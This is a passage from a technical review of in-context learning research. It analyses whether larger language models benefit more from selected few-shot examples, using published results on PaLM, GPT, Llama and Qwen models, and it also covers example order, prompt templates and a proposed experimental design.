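3. The method scores each candidate by how confident the model was.
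4. For each label, it takes the candidate with the highest score, then adds more, with a penalty for similarity to those already selected.
5. Five of the selected examples go in front of each test input, and the model answers again.

The confidence score is the negative entropy of the label probabilities:

F = Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The sum runs over the labels c, and p(c) is the model's rescaled probability for label c. Take two invented film reviews. The model gives "A warm and very funny script" a 95% chance of being positive, and "It has its moments" a 60% chance. Their scores are:

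- 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 = −0.049 − 0.150 = −0.199
- 0.60 ln 0.60 + 0.40 ln 0.40 = −0.306 − 0.367 = −0.673

With two labels, the score ranges from −0.693 for an even split to 0 for complete certainty. The first review is therefore the better candidate. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so an input that the model confidently gets wrong also scores near 0 and can enter the prompt with a wrong label.

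Selecting examples separately for each label matters because a model can be more confident about some labels than others, and the highest-scoring examples overall might all have the same label. If the model never predicted a label, the method assigns it to the inputs for which the model gave that label the highest probability. To penalize similarity, the method puts the scores and similarities on a common scale, then subtracts from each candidate's score 0.2 times its similarity to the closest example already selected.

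The random baseline also uses the model's own labels and spreads the examples across them, but it ignores confidence and similarity. The selection gain in this study therefore comes from choosing confident and varied examples, not from balancing the labels.

### Having examples and choosing them

| Average over 15 tasks | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot accuracy | 64.18 | 68.21 |
| Accuracy, random self-labelled examples | 66.34 | 72.47 |
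| Accuracy, selected self-labelled examples | 66.98 | 73.80 |
| Gain from random examples | 2.16 | 4.26 |
| **Selection gain** | 0.64 | 1.33 |
| Total gain | 2.80 | 5.59 |
| Selection gain as a share of the total | 23% | 24% |

Both parts of the gain roughly double with size, so selection accounts for almost the same share of the total in both models. The larger model's total gain is 2.79 points bigger, and 2.10 of those points come from random examples. (The paper expresses the total gains as 4.36% and 8.19%, which are percentages of the zero-shot accuracy and not points.)

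The large share from random examples fits Min and colleagues' finding that even random labels do little harm. In a more recent blog post, *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many correctly labelled examples. On one dataset, a single example with a random label came within a point of the result with correct labels. The post used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 for three datasets and the 8-billion-parameter version for a fourth, so it does not compare model sizes.

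The selection gain still doubled in the PaLM study. As a share of the errors made with random examples, it rose more, from 1.9% to 4.8%. Whether the increase reflects a real effect of model size depends on how consistent it is across tasks.

### The selection gain task by task

The selection gains and differences below were calculated for this reference from the published scores. Of the tasks not introduced earlier, StoryCloze requires the model to choose the right ending to a story, and WSC requires it to identify what a pronoun refers to. PIQA covers everyday physical tasks, and COPA covers causes and effects. RACE-m is the middle-school version of RACE-h.

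| Task | Options | 540B accuracy, random examples | Selection gain, 62B | Selection gain, 540B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 56.4 | −2.66 | 3.78 | 6.44 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 3 | 50.7 | −2.20 | 3.30 | 5.50 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 3 | 53.6 | 1.20 | 4.90 | 3.70 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 3 | 55.3 | 3.17 | 4.34 | 1.17 |
| RACE-h | 4 | 49.2 | 0.95 | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| RACE-m | 4 | 69.3 | 1.04 | 1.32 | 0.28 |
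| WiC | 2 | 57.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| StoryCloze | 2 | 83.5 | 2.35 | 2.30 | −0.05 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 90.2 | 0.46 | 0.03 | −0.43 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 86.0 | 2.87 | 2.20 | −0.67 |
| WSC | 2 | 87.4 | 2.80 | 2.10 | −0.70 |
| Winogrande | 2 | 85.6 | 0.79 | −0.08 | −0.87 |
| PIQA | 2 | 84.3 | −0.11 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| RTE | 2 | 81.2 | 0.00 | −1.45 | −1.45 |
| COPA | 2 | 97.0 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| **Mean** | | 72.5 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.68 |

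The larger model gains more from selection on six tasks, less on eight and the same on one. On average it gains 0.68 points more (the rounded averages give 0.69). The 15 differences have a standard deviation of 2.52, so the standard error of their mean is 2.52/√15, or 0.65. The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.1 points, so size may make no difference, or the larger model may gain up to about 2 points more.

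The mean also depends heavily on a few tasks. The median difference is −0.05 points. The mean is −0.45 without ARC-Challenge and the first two rounds of ANLI, although removing the three most favourable tasks is bound to lower it. Counting each dataset once is fairer, because the three rounds of ANLI are not independent tests, and neither are the two halves of ARC or of RACE. This leaves 11 datasets, with a mean difference of 0.01 points.

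On the two tasks where the models' gains from example selection differ most, about 40% of the difference comes from selection lowering the smaller model's accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, it fell from 49.6% with random examples to 47.0% with selected ones, below the zero-shot score of 48.2%. The same happened on round 2 of ANLI.

The larger model gained more from example selection than the smaller one on the six harder tasks, where it scored below 70% with random examples, and less on the eight easier ones, where it scored above 80%. Compared with the smaller model's gain, its gain was on average 2.9 points larger on the harder tasks and 0.9 points smaller on the easier ones. A ceiling effect probably explains part of this, but not all, because on the easier tasks the larger model had only about a fifth fewer errors to remove than the smaller one, while its selection gain was almost 90% lower.

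Larger models may benefit more from example selection only when the task is hard. The evidence is thin, because the pattern was noticed only after the results were in and the six harder tasks come from three datasets. Five of the six tasks also have three or four options and accuracies between 49% and 57%, so the number of options could matter as much as the difficulty.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. COPA has 100 test items, so the larger model's 3-point loss there is three questions. On WiC, the smaller model scored exactly 49.53% whether it had no examples, random examples or selected ones, which suggests it gave the same answer to every item. The paper reports a single score for each task and setting, so readers can't tell how much the results would change with a different draw of 64 inputs.

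Nine of the 15 tasks are multiple-choice questions without fixed labels, so they are not strictly few-shot classification, and balancing the labels means little for them. RACE is further complicated because even its zero-shot prompts contain other solved questions about the same passage. On the six tasks with fixed labels, the selection gain rises from 0.44 points at 62 billion parameters to 1.85 at 540 billion. These tasks appear more favourable to the claim, but the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of 1.1 and comes entirely from ANLI. The larger model gained no more than the smaller one on BoolQ, RTE or WiC.

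### Why the larger model might gain more

Wan and colleagues hypothesise that larger models are better at learning from good examples, citing Wei and colleagues' experiments with changed labels in support. One of their own comparisons fits this hypothesis. Replacing random self-labelled examples with five random, correctly labelled examples from each task's training set raised the larger model's average accuracy by 0.8 points but made almost no difference to the smaller model's. However, the larger model's advantage again comes entirely from ANLI and ARC-Challenge. The two kinds of example also came from different pools, so they differed in more than their labels.

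Alternatively, the larger model may be better at identifying good examples but no better at using them. The method works only if the model tends to be right when it is confident. Wan and Sun (2023), in *Zero-shot adaptive prompting of large language models*, acknowledge this dependence and rely on earlier evidence that the confidence of large models is informative. In the PaLM study, inputs with higher confidence scores tended to have correct labels more often at both model sizes. If confidence is more closely related to correctness in the larger model, the same procedure gives it better examples.

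Wan and colleagues also found that examples help more on tasks where the model is less certain. For the 540-billion-parameter model, they plotted each task's relative improvement over zero-shot accuracy against the average confidence score of its 64 inputs, and the tasks with the lowest confidence improved the most. PaLM 2-M, a model from the next generation, showed the same trend on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers' explanation is that a model already confident about a task has little left to learn from examples. A user can therefore estimate whether examples will help before labelling anything.

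However, this finding concerns the total gain, not the part due to selection. It is also confounded by the number of options, because the confidence score is not adjusted for it. The lowest possible score is −0.69 with two options and −1.39 with four, so tasks with more options can look more uncertain. The larger model's total gain averages 8.8 points on the seven tasks with three or four options and 2.7 on the eight with two. Some of the apparent effect of uncertainty may therefore come from the number of options.

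The finding also doesn't explain why the larger model gained more, because it comes from comparing tasks within one model. If confidence had the same effect across models, a larger and more confident model would gain less from examples.

### The problem with self-labelled examples

Each PaLM model labelled its own examples, so the two models received different prompts. The larger model was more accurate zero-shot, so more of its candidates had correct labels. Going by average accuracy, about 44 of its 64 candidates would be right, compared with 41 for the smaller model. The gap is wider on the first round of ANLI, at roughly 31 against 24, and may explain some of the larger model's advantage there. A gap in correct labels is a poor explanation for the advantage on ARC-Challenge, where the two models' zero-shot accuracies differ by only 2.4 points.

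These estimates cover the whole pool of candidates. The accuracy of the examples that reached the prompt matters more, but the results tables do not include it. A cleaner test would give both models the same examples with the same labels, chosen well in one condition and at random in the other. Any difference in selection gain would then come from how the models use the examples.

Later work confirms that self-labelling depends on what the model can already do. *From Cross-Task Examples to In-Task Prompts* (2025) tested two methods in which Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters generated its own examples. Neither helped much, which the paper attributes to the model's poor understanding of the tasks from their descriptions alone. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found that labels inferred by Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters could work as well as human labels.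 On a survey dataset, accuracy was 71.7% when the prompt used the model's inferred labels and 71.2% when the same examples had human labels.

The second paper also found that equally accurate labels worked less well when they were less consistent with one another. Correcting for label accuracy alone would therefore not make two models' prompts comparable, since the larger model's labels may also be more consistent. The two papers illustrate this confound, but they don't measure it because they used different methods and tasks.

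Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, show how much selecting examples by confidence can matter. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini label large numbers of inputs and kept only the most confident tenth. With this filter, the self-labelled examples matched or beat a baseline of up to 16 correctly labelled examples on every dataset. Without it, they fell short in 20 of 32 settings. The paper reports results for whichever number of self-labelled examples worked best on each task, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would in use. OpenAI has not disclosed either model's size, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of parameter count.

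A model can also revise its labels instead of filtering them. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) have the model relabel each input repeatedly, using its previous answers to other inputs as examples.

### Results on other kinds of task

The PaLM study also covers five tasks with short free-text answers, such as trivia questions. On these tasks, example selection raised the average share of exact answers by 1.88 points at 62 billion parameters and by 1.72 at 540 billion, so the larger model did not benefit more.

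On reasoning tasks, the smaller model benefited more. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Self-Adaptive Prompting*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier version of the method on the same two models, using six sets of arithmetic and common-sense problems. Each example contained a worked solution written by the model, and the method selected problems on which the model's repeated attempts agreed. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 66.3% at 62 billion parameters and from 80.3% to 83.8% at 540 billion. Much of the difference arose because the larger model had fewer errors to correct. The examples removed 24% of the smaller model's errors and 18% of the larger one's.

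That earlier paper has no random baseline, but it includes a method that chooses varied problems without checking the model's confidence. This method lowered the smaller model's accuracy below its zero-shot level, to 49.6%, and raised the larger model's to 83.4%. Selecting by agreement therefore scored 16.7 points higher than selecting for variety at 62 billion parameters, but only 0.4 points higher at 540 billion. Three quarters of the 16.7-point gap comes from one dataset, MultiArith, on which the variety method scored 9.4%. The researchers conclude that wrong examples often hurt smaller models but do little harm to larger ones.

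This is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger models are more sensitive to the quality of their examples. One possible explanation is that a bad worked solution does more harm than a wrong label. In one of the paper's illustrations, the 62-billion-parameter model was given an example that kept halving its result for no reason, and then did the same with the new problem. A model that writes more bad solutions also benefits more from a method that filters them out.

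Two studies that did not rely on self-labelling also found no advantage for larger models. Zhang and colleagues' selection method produced smaller gains on the larger GPT-3 models, and *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that model size made no clear difference to how selection methods ranked.

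## Other tests of example choice and order at several sizes

Other researchers have tried different ways of choosing examples on models of several sizes, and their results point in both directions:

- Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a selection policy on GPT-2 and then applied it to three GPT-3 models.
- Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, chose examples that separate the two labels a model is torn between.
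- Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning*, chose examples that make the new input easier for the model to predict.
- Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Select*, let a small fine-tuned classifier help choose the examples.
- *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* compares similar, varied and surprising examples on 15 GPT and OPT models.
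- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, chose one large set of examples per task.
- Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau (2023), in *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels*, gave models increasing numbers of similar examples.

*Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2023) compared models across a wider range of sizes, from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters, but that comparison used generation tasks, not classification.

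The table gives the gain in points for the smallest and largest models with published figures.

| Study | Smaller and larger model | Examples | Compared with | Gain, smaller | Gain, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | GPT-2 345M, GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7B) | 4 | Random examples | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Gao and colleagues | Flan-PaLM 2 M and L (sizes undisclosed) | 4 or 8 | Similar examples | 3.9 | 1.4 |
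| Peng and colleagues | GPT2-XL 1.5B, Llama 2 7B | 4 and 8 | Similar examples | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | Similar examples, re-ranked | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| *Active Learning Principles* | GPT and OPT, 125M to 30B | 16 | Random examples | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3 8B, 70B | 128 | Random examples | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | Qwen2.5 3B, 72B | 128 | Random examples | 5.4 | 5.7 |
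| Milios and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 70B | Full window | 20 similar examples | 0.6 | 1.6 |

In the table, only three of these studies compare chosen examples with random ones, so most of the figures are not strictly selection gains. The last row measures the benefit of adding examples rather than choosing better ones. The studies also differ in who chose the examples, how many they used and how much room the models had to improve, and any of these differences can determine which model size gains more.

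### The baseline

Gao and colleagues start with examples that resemble the new input. They then prompt the model without examples to find the two labels it rates most probable for that input. For "Ok! I like making friends", these were "love" and "joy". The method keeps only the similar examples whose correct label is one of these two and which the model had misclassified as the other.

They tested this on three tasks with fine distinctions between labels: types of sexist comment, five grades of sentiment, and 28 categories of emotion. The smaller model gained more over plain similar examples. But the paper also gives scores for other baselines, and with these the comparison changes:

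| Gain in macro F1 over | Flan-PaLM 2 M | Flan-PaLM 2 L |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Fixed, hand-picked examples, one per label | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| No examples | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Compared with no examples, the larger model gains more. The order reverses because similar examples lowered the smaller model's score by 1.3 points and raised the larger model's by 1.9. A third of the smaller model's 3.9-point gain over similar examples therefore only makes up for the 1.3 points lost with those examples. None of the three baselines uses randomly drawn examples, so the study doesn't show which model gains more from example selection.

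### Room to improve

Peng and colleagues retrieve 30 similar examples and rank them by how well they prepare the model for the new input. For an input x and a set of examples c, they look for the lowest value of

H(x | c) = H(x, c) − H(c)

H measures, in bits, how unlikely a text is under the model, so the difference measures how unlikely the input is given the examples. If one set of examples has an H of 300 bits alone and 340 with the input, and another has 200 and 250, the method picks the first set because the input adds 40 bits rather than 50. The method doesn't use the new input's label.

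Across seven classification tasks, this beat plain similar examples by 3.6 points on GPT2-XL and 1.8 on Llama 2 7B. On three of the tasks, the paper also gives scores with random examples for both models, which allows a proper comparison of selection gains:

| Task | GPT2-XL 1.5B, random and chosen | Errors removed | Llama 2 7B, random and chosen | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 68.8, 82.0 | 42% | 94.4, 95.4 | 18% |
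| Product reviews (CR) | 67.8, 81.0 | 41% | 92.3, 93.1 | 10% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 56.7, 91.0 | 79% | 70.9, 85.8 | 51% |

On the two review tasks, the larger model had fewer than 8 points left to gain. This ceiling effect explains much of the difference in points, but not the difference in the share of errors removed. The third task had almost no ceiling effect, and the smaller model with four chosen examples scored higher than the larger model with eight.

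This is therefore the clearest result in favour of small models, although the two families compared differ in much more than size. GPT2-XL also had half as many examples, because longer prompts overflowed its context window. Peng and colleagues did test Llama 2 at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, but they published the larger model's averages only in a chart.

Jiang and colleagues used the same seven tasks and instruction-tuned models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small classifier, on each task's full training set and used it to estimate label probabilities for the new input and for 30 similar candidate examples. Candidates scored higher if their probabilities resembled those of the input. This method beat two earlier ways of re-ranking similar examples by 5.5 and 6.1 points on Gemma 2 2B, but by only about 2 points each on Qwen2.5 7B.

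The selected examples may also reveal RoBERTa's prediction to the language model. If RoBERTa classifies a review as negative, the method favours examples that RoBERTa also classifies as negative, and most of these will have that label. On four of the tasks, RoBERTa alone averaged 84.0%, while Gemma 2 2B with examples chosen using RoBERTa averaged 79.3%. A weak model has more to gain from seeing RoBERTa's prediction, so the larger gain at 2 billion parameters may have little to do with in-context learning.

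Similar examples can leak the answer in the same way, though less strongly. In Gao and colleagues' three tasks, 31% of the retrieved examples had the same label as the test item, and their method raised this to 44%. *Active Learning Principles* reports that replacing the labels of similar examples with random ones lowers accuracy markedly on most datasets. By contrast, wrong labels did little harm when Min and colleagues used randomly drawn examples.

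In that study, similar examples helped small models a great deal. Averaged over 15 classification tasks, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with similar examples outperformed GPT-NeoX (20 billion) with random ones. Similar examples ranked first at nearly every size, and the paper reports no trend with model size. However, a stable ranking doesn't show that the gain is stable, since a method could lead by 15 points on a small model and by 3 on a large one and still rank first.

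### Examples chosen for one model and used by another

The policy of Zhang and colleagues (2022) picks one example at a time. It learned from GPT-2 by trial and error, with a reward equal to the change in validation accuracy when an example joins the prompt:

r = accuracy with the example − accuracy without it

The policy sees how many examples are already in the prompt and which label probabilities GPT-2 gives a candidate. It does not see the text of the candidate, which is what allows it to work on new tasks and new models. On tasks absent from its training, it raised GPT-2's average accuracy from 59.6% to 65.4%. On GPT-3, it achieved almost nothing:

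| Change from random examples | Ada | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's policy, with a correction for label bias | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-2's policy, no correction | 1.1 | −1.6 | 1.8 |
| Examples chosen for GPT-2, with the correction | 1.9 | −0.8 | 1.0 |
| Examples chosen for GPT-2, no correction | 0.9 | −4.5 | 0.2 |

The correction is contextual calibration, which the GPT-2 results also use. Zhang and colleagues interpret the fading gain as a sign of abilities that emerge in larger models, but their results suggest a simpler explanation, that the gain faded because the policy was moved to a different model. Most of the gain had already disappeared on Ada, which EleutherAI estimated at about 350 million parameters, almost the same size as the GPT-2 model. Retraining the policy on each GPT-3 model would have separated the two explanations, but it was too expensive. The Curie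 figures also come from a single random set.

Selecting examples may still help larger models less, because their accuracy depends less on which examples they get. With the correction, the standard deviation of accuracy across random sets averaged 11.5 points for GPT-2, 5.1 for Ada and 3.2 for Babbage. If most sets work about equally well, even a perfect selection method can improve accuracy only slightly. But the largest drop in variation is again between GPT-2 and Ada, so it probably reflects differences in training as well as size.

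The 2025 study by Zhang, Li and colleagues includes a similar test within the Qwen2.5 family. As a baseline, they drew five random sets of 128 examples for each task and kept the one that worked best on the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters. On four tasks with a limited choice of answers, the chosen sets beat the average random set by 3.9 points on that model. On the models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the differences were −0.1, −1.1, −5.9 and 0.8 points. The large deficit at 32 billion came almost entirely from one very low score on CommonsenseQA. This pattern did not hold for Llama 3, where the sets chosen on the 8-billion model scored 0.3 points below the average random set on that model and 1.7 points above it on the 70-billion model.

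Other evidence suggests that a good example for one model can be a poor one for another. Peng and colleagues gave several models the same three random selections of examples. On film reviews with one example, the second selection beat the third on Llama 2 7B but lost to it on Llama 2 13B. In *Active Learning Principles*, the smaller GPT models did better with examples that were unsurprising to them, while GPT-NeoX began to benefit from surprising ones. A method that always selects the same kind of example will therefore suit some sizes better than others.

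### The same examples at every size

Gradient matching, the main method in the 2025 study, holds up better across sizes. It rests on the idea that good examples for a prompt are also good examples for training. A small model first learns the task by adjusting a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt, with its own weights unchanged. At several points in this training, the researchers record each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the artificial tokens. They then look for a small set D whose average gradient G(D) is closest to that of the whole training set T:

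D* = argmin ‖G(T) − G(D)‖

A greedy search adds one example at a time and then tries up to 32 swaps. Reversing the search to find the worst match often lowered accuracy well below that of random examples, so the match is a useful measure. The method requires a lot of labelled data, up to 50,000 training items per task.

The smallest model of each family chose the examples, and every model in the family received the same ones, with correct labels. Differences in selection gain within a family therefore can't come from some models having better examples, as they could in the PaLM study, where this was the main problem. The table shows gains over the average of five random sets of examples, calculated from the published scores. MNLI has the same three-way classification as ANLI, and SST-5 has five grades of sentiment.

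| Selection gain | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, 128 examples | 7.7 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 11.8 | 19.1 |
| SST-5, 128 examples | 2.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA, 128 examples | 1.0 | −0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| HellaSwag, 128 examples | 4.5 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
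| **Mean, 128 examples** | 3.8 | 5.9 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| **Mean, averaged over 4 to 128 examples** | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

With 128 examples, the largest model in each family gained the most on average. For Qwen2.5, this was only because of MNLI. On the other three tasks, the 3-billion model gained an average of 6.1 points and the 72-billion model 1.2. Without MNLI, Llama 3 70B still gained more than the 8-billion model, but the difference shrank from 2.1 points to 0.5. The larger model's advantage in the PaLM study also depended heavily on ANLI. Both datasets test whether one text implies another, so this may be the kind of task on which large models benefit more from good examples.

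The MNLI gains deserve some suspicion, though. Averaged over prompts with 4 to 128 examples, the gain is 9.9 points at 3 billion parameters and 6.5 at 72 billion, so the trend with size reverses. The 72-billion model also had unusual room to improve, since it scored only 58% with random examples. (Another table in the paper gives 62% for the same setting, which would make the gain 15.7 points rather than 19.1.) In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B scored 76% on MNLI with eight random examples, about the same as the 72-billion model with 128 chosen ones. The prompts differ, but the larger model seems to have performed well below its ability with random examples.

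Qwen2.5 7B scored the same 31.88% on MNLI with random examples as with four other ways of choosing them. It presumably gave every input the same label, so the comparison could not reveal a benefit from any of these methods.

The researchers also gave the examples chosen by Qwen2.5 3B to five commercial or very large models. The models' average gains over nine tasks, five of which require free-form output, ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.3 points. On the four tasks in the table, however, DeepSeek-V3 gained only 0.2 points on average, and its MNLI score rose from 85.2% to 85.3%. Each task had at most 300 test items, which is too few to detect a gain of a few points on any single task.

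### More examples

Adding examples can raise or lower the gain from selection. More examples give a large model more to learn from, but they also make a random set more representative, which leaves less for selection to improve. The gradient-matching study tested the second effect directly. When the number of examples rose from 128 to 1,024, the selection gain of Qwen2.5 72B on MNLI fell to 3.9 points. The longer prompt also lowered the model's accuracy with chosen examples from 77.3% to 58.9%.

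Milios and colleagues studied tasks with so many labels that a prompt may not have room for all of them. Their three intent datasets each have between 64 and 150 labels for the purpose of a message, such as why a customer is writing to a bank. For each new message, a separate retrieval model finds the most similar examples in a pool with 5 or 10 per label. The prompt includes only these examples, and so only a shortlist of likely labels.

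Larger models gained more from long prompts. On one dataset, OPT 175B and LLaMA 65B kept improving as the number of examples rose towards 110, while OPT 13B stopped improving and LLaMA 7B got slightly worse. With Llama 2, going from 20 examples to as many as fit in 4,096 tokens raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.6 at 70 billion, over three datasets and two pool sizes. The larger model improved in all six cases and the smaller one in four. The difference in points understates the larger model's advantage because it had fewer errors left to correct.

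Like Wei and colleagues' result with meaningless labels, this result is evidence about the number of examples rather than their quality. Each added example is less similar to the new message than those already in the prompt, and these less similar examples may also be reducing a small model's accuracy.

Milios and colleagues also tested the value of similarity more directly, by replacing the retrieved examples with others that had the same labels but were less similar to the message. Accuracy fell for both OPT 175B and LLaMA 7B. The loss grew with the number of examples for OPT 175B but stayed about constant for LLaMA 7B. The two models come from different families, so this difference doesn't show that larger models depend more on well-chosen examples. Milios and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's much larger training set made it less dependent on the examples. On GoEmotions, a dataset of emotions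 in online comments, the replacement made almost no difference to either model's accuracy.

### Order

Even well-chosen examples can work badly in the wrong order. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy still depended on order in GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and that a good order for one model was often not good for another. The order of examples, like the choice of examples, therefore has to suit the model.

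Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of example order and example choice on GPT-2. They drew 30 random sets of four examples for each of four tasks, tried all 24 orders of every set, and kept the order that did best on 100 labelled validation items. This raised accuracy by 8.1 points on average. However, some sets still did poorly even in their best order, and accuracy on news topics ranged from 32.7% to 79.6% depending on the set.

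Lu and colleagues' method for ordering examples needs no labelled validation data. The model generates inputs that resemble the examples, and the method picks the order that spreads the model's predictions on those inputs most evenly across the labels. When Zhang and colleagues tested this method on GPT-2, it added 3.9 points, two thirds of what their own learned policy added on new tasks.

Milios and colleagues measured order sensitivity at two LLaMA sizes by placing the most similar example either first or last. Last was better every time:

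| Dataset | OPT 13B, first and last | LLaMA 7B, first and last | LLaMA 65B, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 73.6, 85.7 | 83.6, 87.6 | 88.1, 90.7 |
| HWU64 | 76.4, 83.6 | 87.0, 87.6 | 89.0, 90.1 |
| CLINC150 | 81.1, 89.2 | 90.2, 91.7 | 93.5, 94.5 |
| **Mean difference** | 9.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

They conclude that larger models are significantly less sensitive to order. Within the LLaMA family, the effect of order differs by less than half a point between sizes, and the better order removed a similar share of the errors, about 15% at 7 billion parameters and 16% at 65 billion. Order had a much larger effect on OPT 13B, which has more parameters than LLaMA 7B but was trained on far less text. These figures suggest that newer models are less sensitive to order mainly because of their training, not their size.

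Choosing examples separately for each input can also make order matter less to the average score. Peng and colleagues shuffled such examples ten times for GPT2-XL, and the variance of its accuracy on film reviews was only 0.90 with random examples and 0.26 with chosen ones. An unlucky order in a single fixed set affects every test item at once, but when each item has its own examples, lucky and unlucky orders largely cancel out in the average. This kind of test is therefore a poor measure of how much order matters for any single prompt.

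### The wording of the prompt

The template, meaning the words around the inputs and labels, is a further choice that a model may handle better or worse as it grows. Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, select templates without labelled data. They score each template by the mutual information between the inputs and the model's answers:

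I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

Here H is the entropy of the label probabilities, which is 1 bit for an even split between two labels and 0 for certainty. A good template has a high first term, because the model uses all the labels, and a low second term, because it is confident about each input. Take two invented reviews and three templates:

| Probability of "positive" | First review | Second review | Mutual information |
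|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits |
| Template B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 − 0.47 = 0 |
| Template C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Only template A leads the model to tell the reviews apart. The score can't detect whether it has them the right way round.

On the largest GPT-3 model, the template selected by the method closed 90% of the accuracy gap between the average template and the best one. The method was less reliable on smaller models. As with the PaLM result, larger models may respond more to a good template, or their confidence may be a better guide to which template is good. The 90% figure favours the second explanation, because it measures how well the method finds the best template rather than how much accuracy that template adds.

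### An experiment that would isolate size

To find out whether larger models benefit more from better examples, researchers would need to separate the model that chooses the examples from the model that uses them. With two sizes from one family, that gives four combinations. These are invented selection gains in points:

| | Small model uses the examples | Large model uses the examples |
|---|---|---|
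| Small model chooses | 2 | 2 |
| Large model chooses | 4 | 4 |

The full table shows that both models use the examples equally well and that the larger one is better at choosing them, because the gains differ between rows (the model that chooses) and not between columns (the model that uses the examples). If the gains differed between columns instead, the larger model would be better at using the examples. When each model chooses its own, the gains are 2 and 4 points, so the larger model seems to benefit more, but these two figures alone don't show which ability is responsible.

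Existing studies fill in only parts of such a table. The PaLM study, Gao and colleagues, and Peng and colleagues all selected examples with the same model they tested. The gradient-matching study fills in the top row, where the small model is used to select examples. None of the studies here tested a small model on examples selected with a larger model from its family. A third row, for a method that uses neither model, such as similarity measured by a separate retrieval model, would give a neutral comparison.

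The other conditions follow from the problems above:

- The models come from one family, with at least four sizes and similar training.
- Every model gets the same number of examples, in the same set of orders, with the same template and scoring method.
- The baseline is random examples from the same pool, with the same balance of labels.
- The tasks leave every model well above chance and well below the ceiling, and the results include the share of errors removed.
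- The whole comparison is repeated with several numbers of examples, such as 4, 16 and 128.

It would also take many draws. If accuracy varies between random sets with a standard deviation of 6 points, roughly the figure for Babbage without the correction, estimating the random baseline to within a standard error of 1 point takes 36 sets. Researchers would also have to run the selection method on several separately drawn pools, because it may do well on one pool by chance. Running all these tests on a model with 70 billion parameters or more is expensive, which may be why the studies with the largest models tend to have the fewest repetitions.

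## How the gain from examples changes with size in instruction-tuned models

For the base models in the GPT-3 and Gopher sweeps, the gain from having any examples mostly grew with size. Instruction-tuned models depend less on examples to identify the kind of answer the user wants, and larger ones tend to follow instructions better, so we might expect their gain to shrink with size. It does in some recent studies of text classification, but a study of models that also take images found that it grew.

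### When zero-shot accuracy catches up

The clearest case of a shrinking gain comes from Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, who tested 12 open models on two tasks in Ukrainian. One was to sort 204 news texts into seven topics, and the other was to predict the outcomes of 196 court cases, also with seven labels. Three of the models belong to the Qwen3 family:

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B |
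|---|---|---|---|
| News, zero-shot | 35.8 | 40.0 | 57.8 |
| News, few-shot | 73.0 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| **News, few-shot gain** | 37.3 | 35.0 | 14.7 |
| Court cases, zero-shot | 24.0 | 37.8 | 38.8 |
| Court cases, few-shot | 33.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |
| **Court cases, few-shot gain** | 9.7 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

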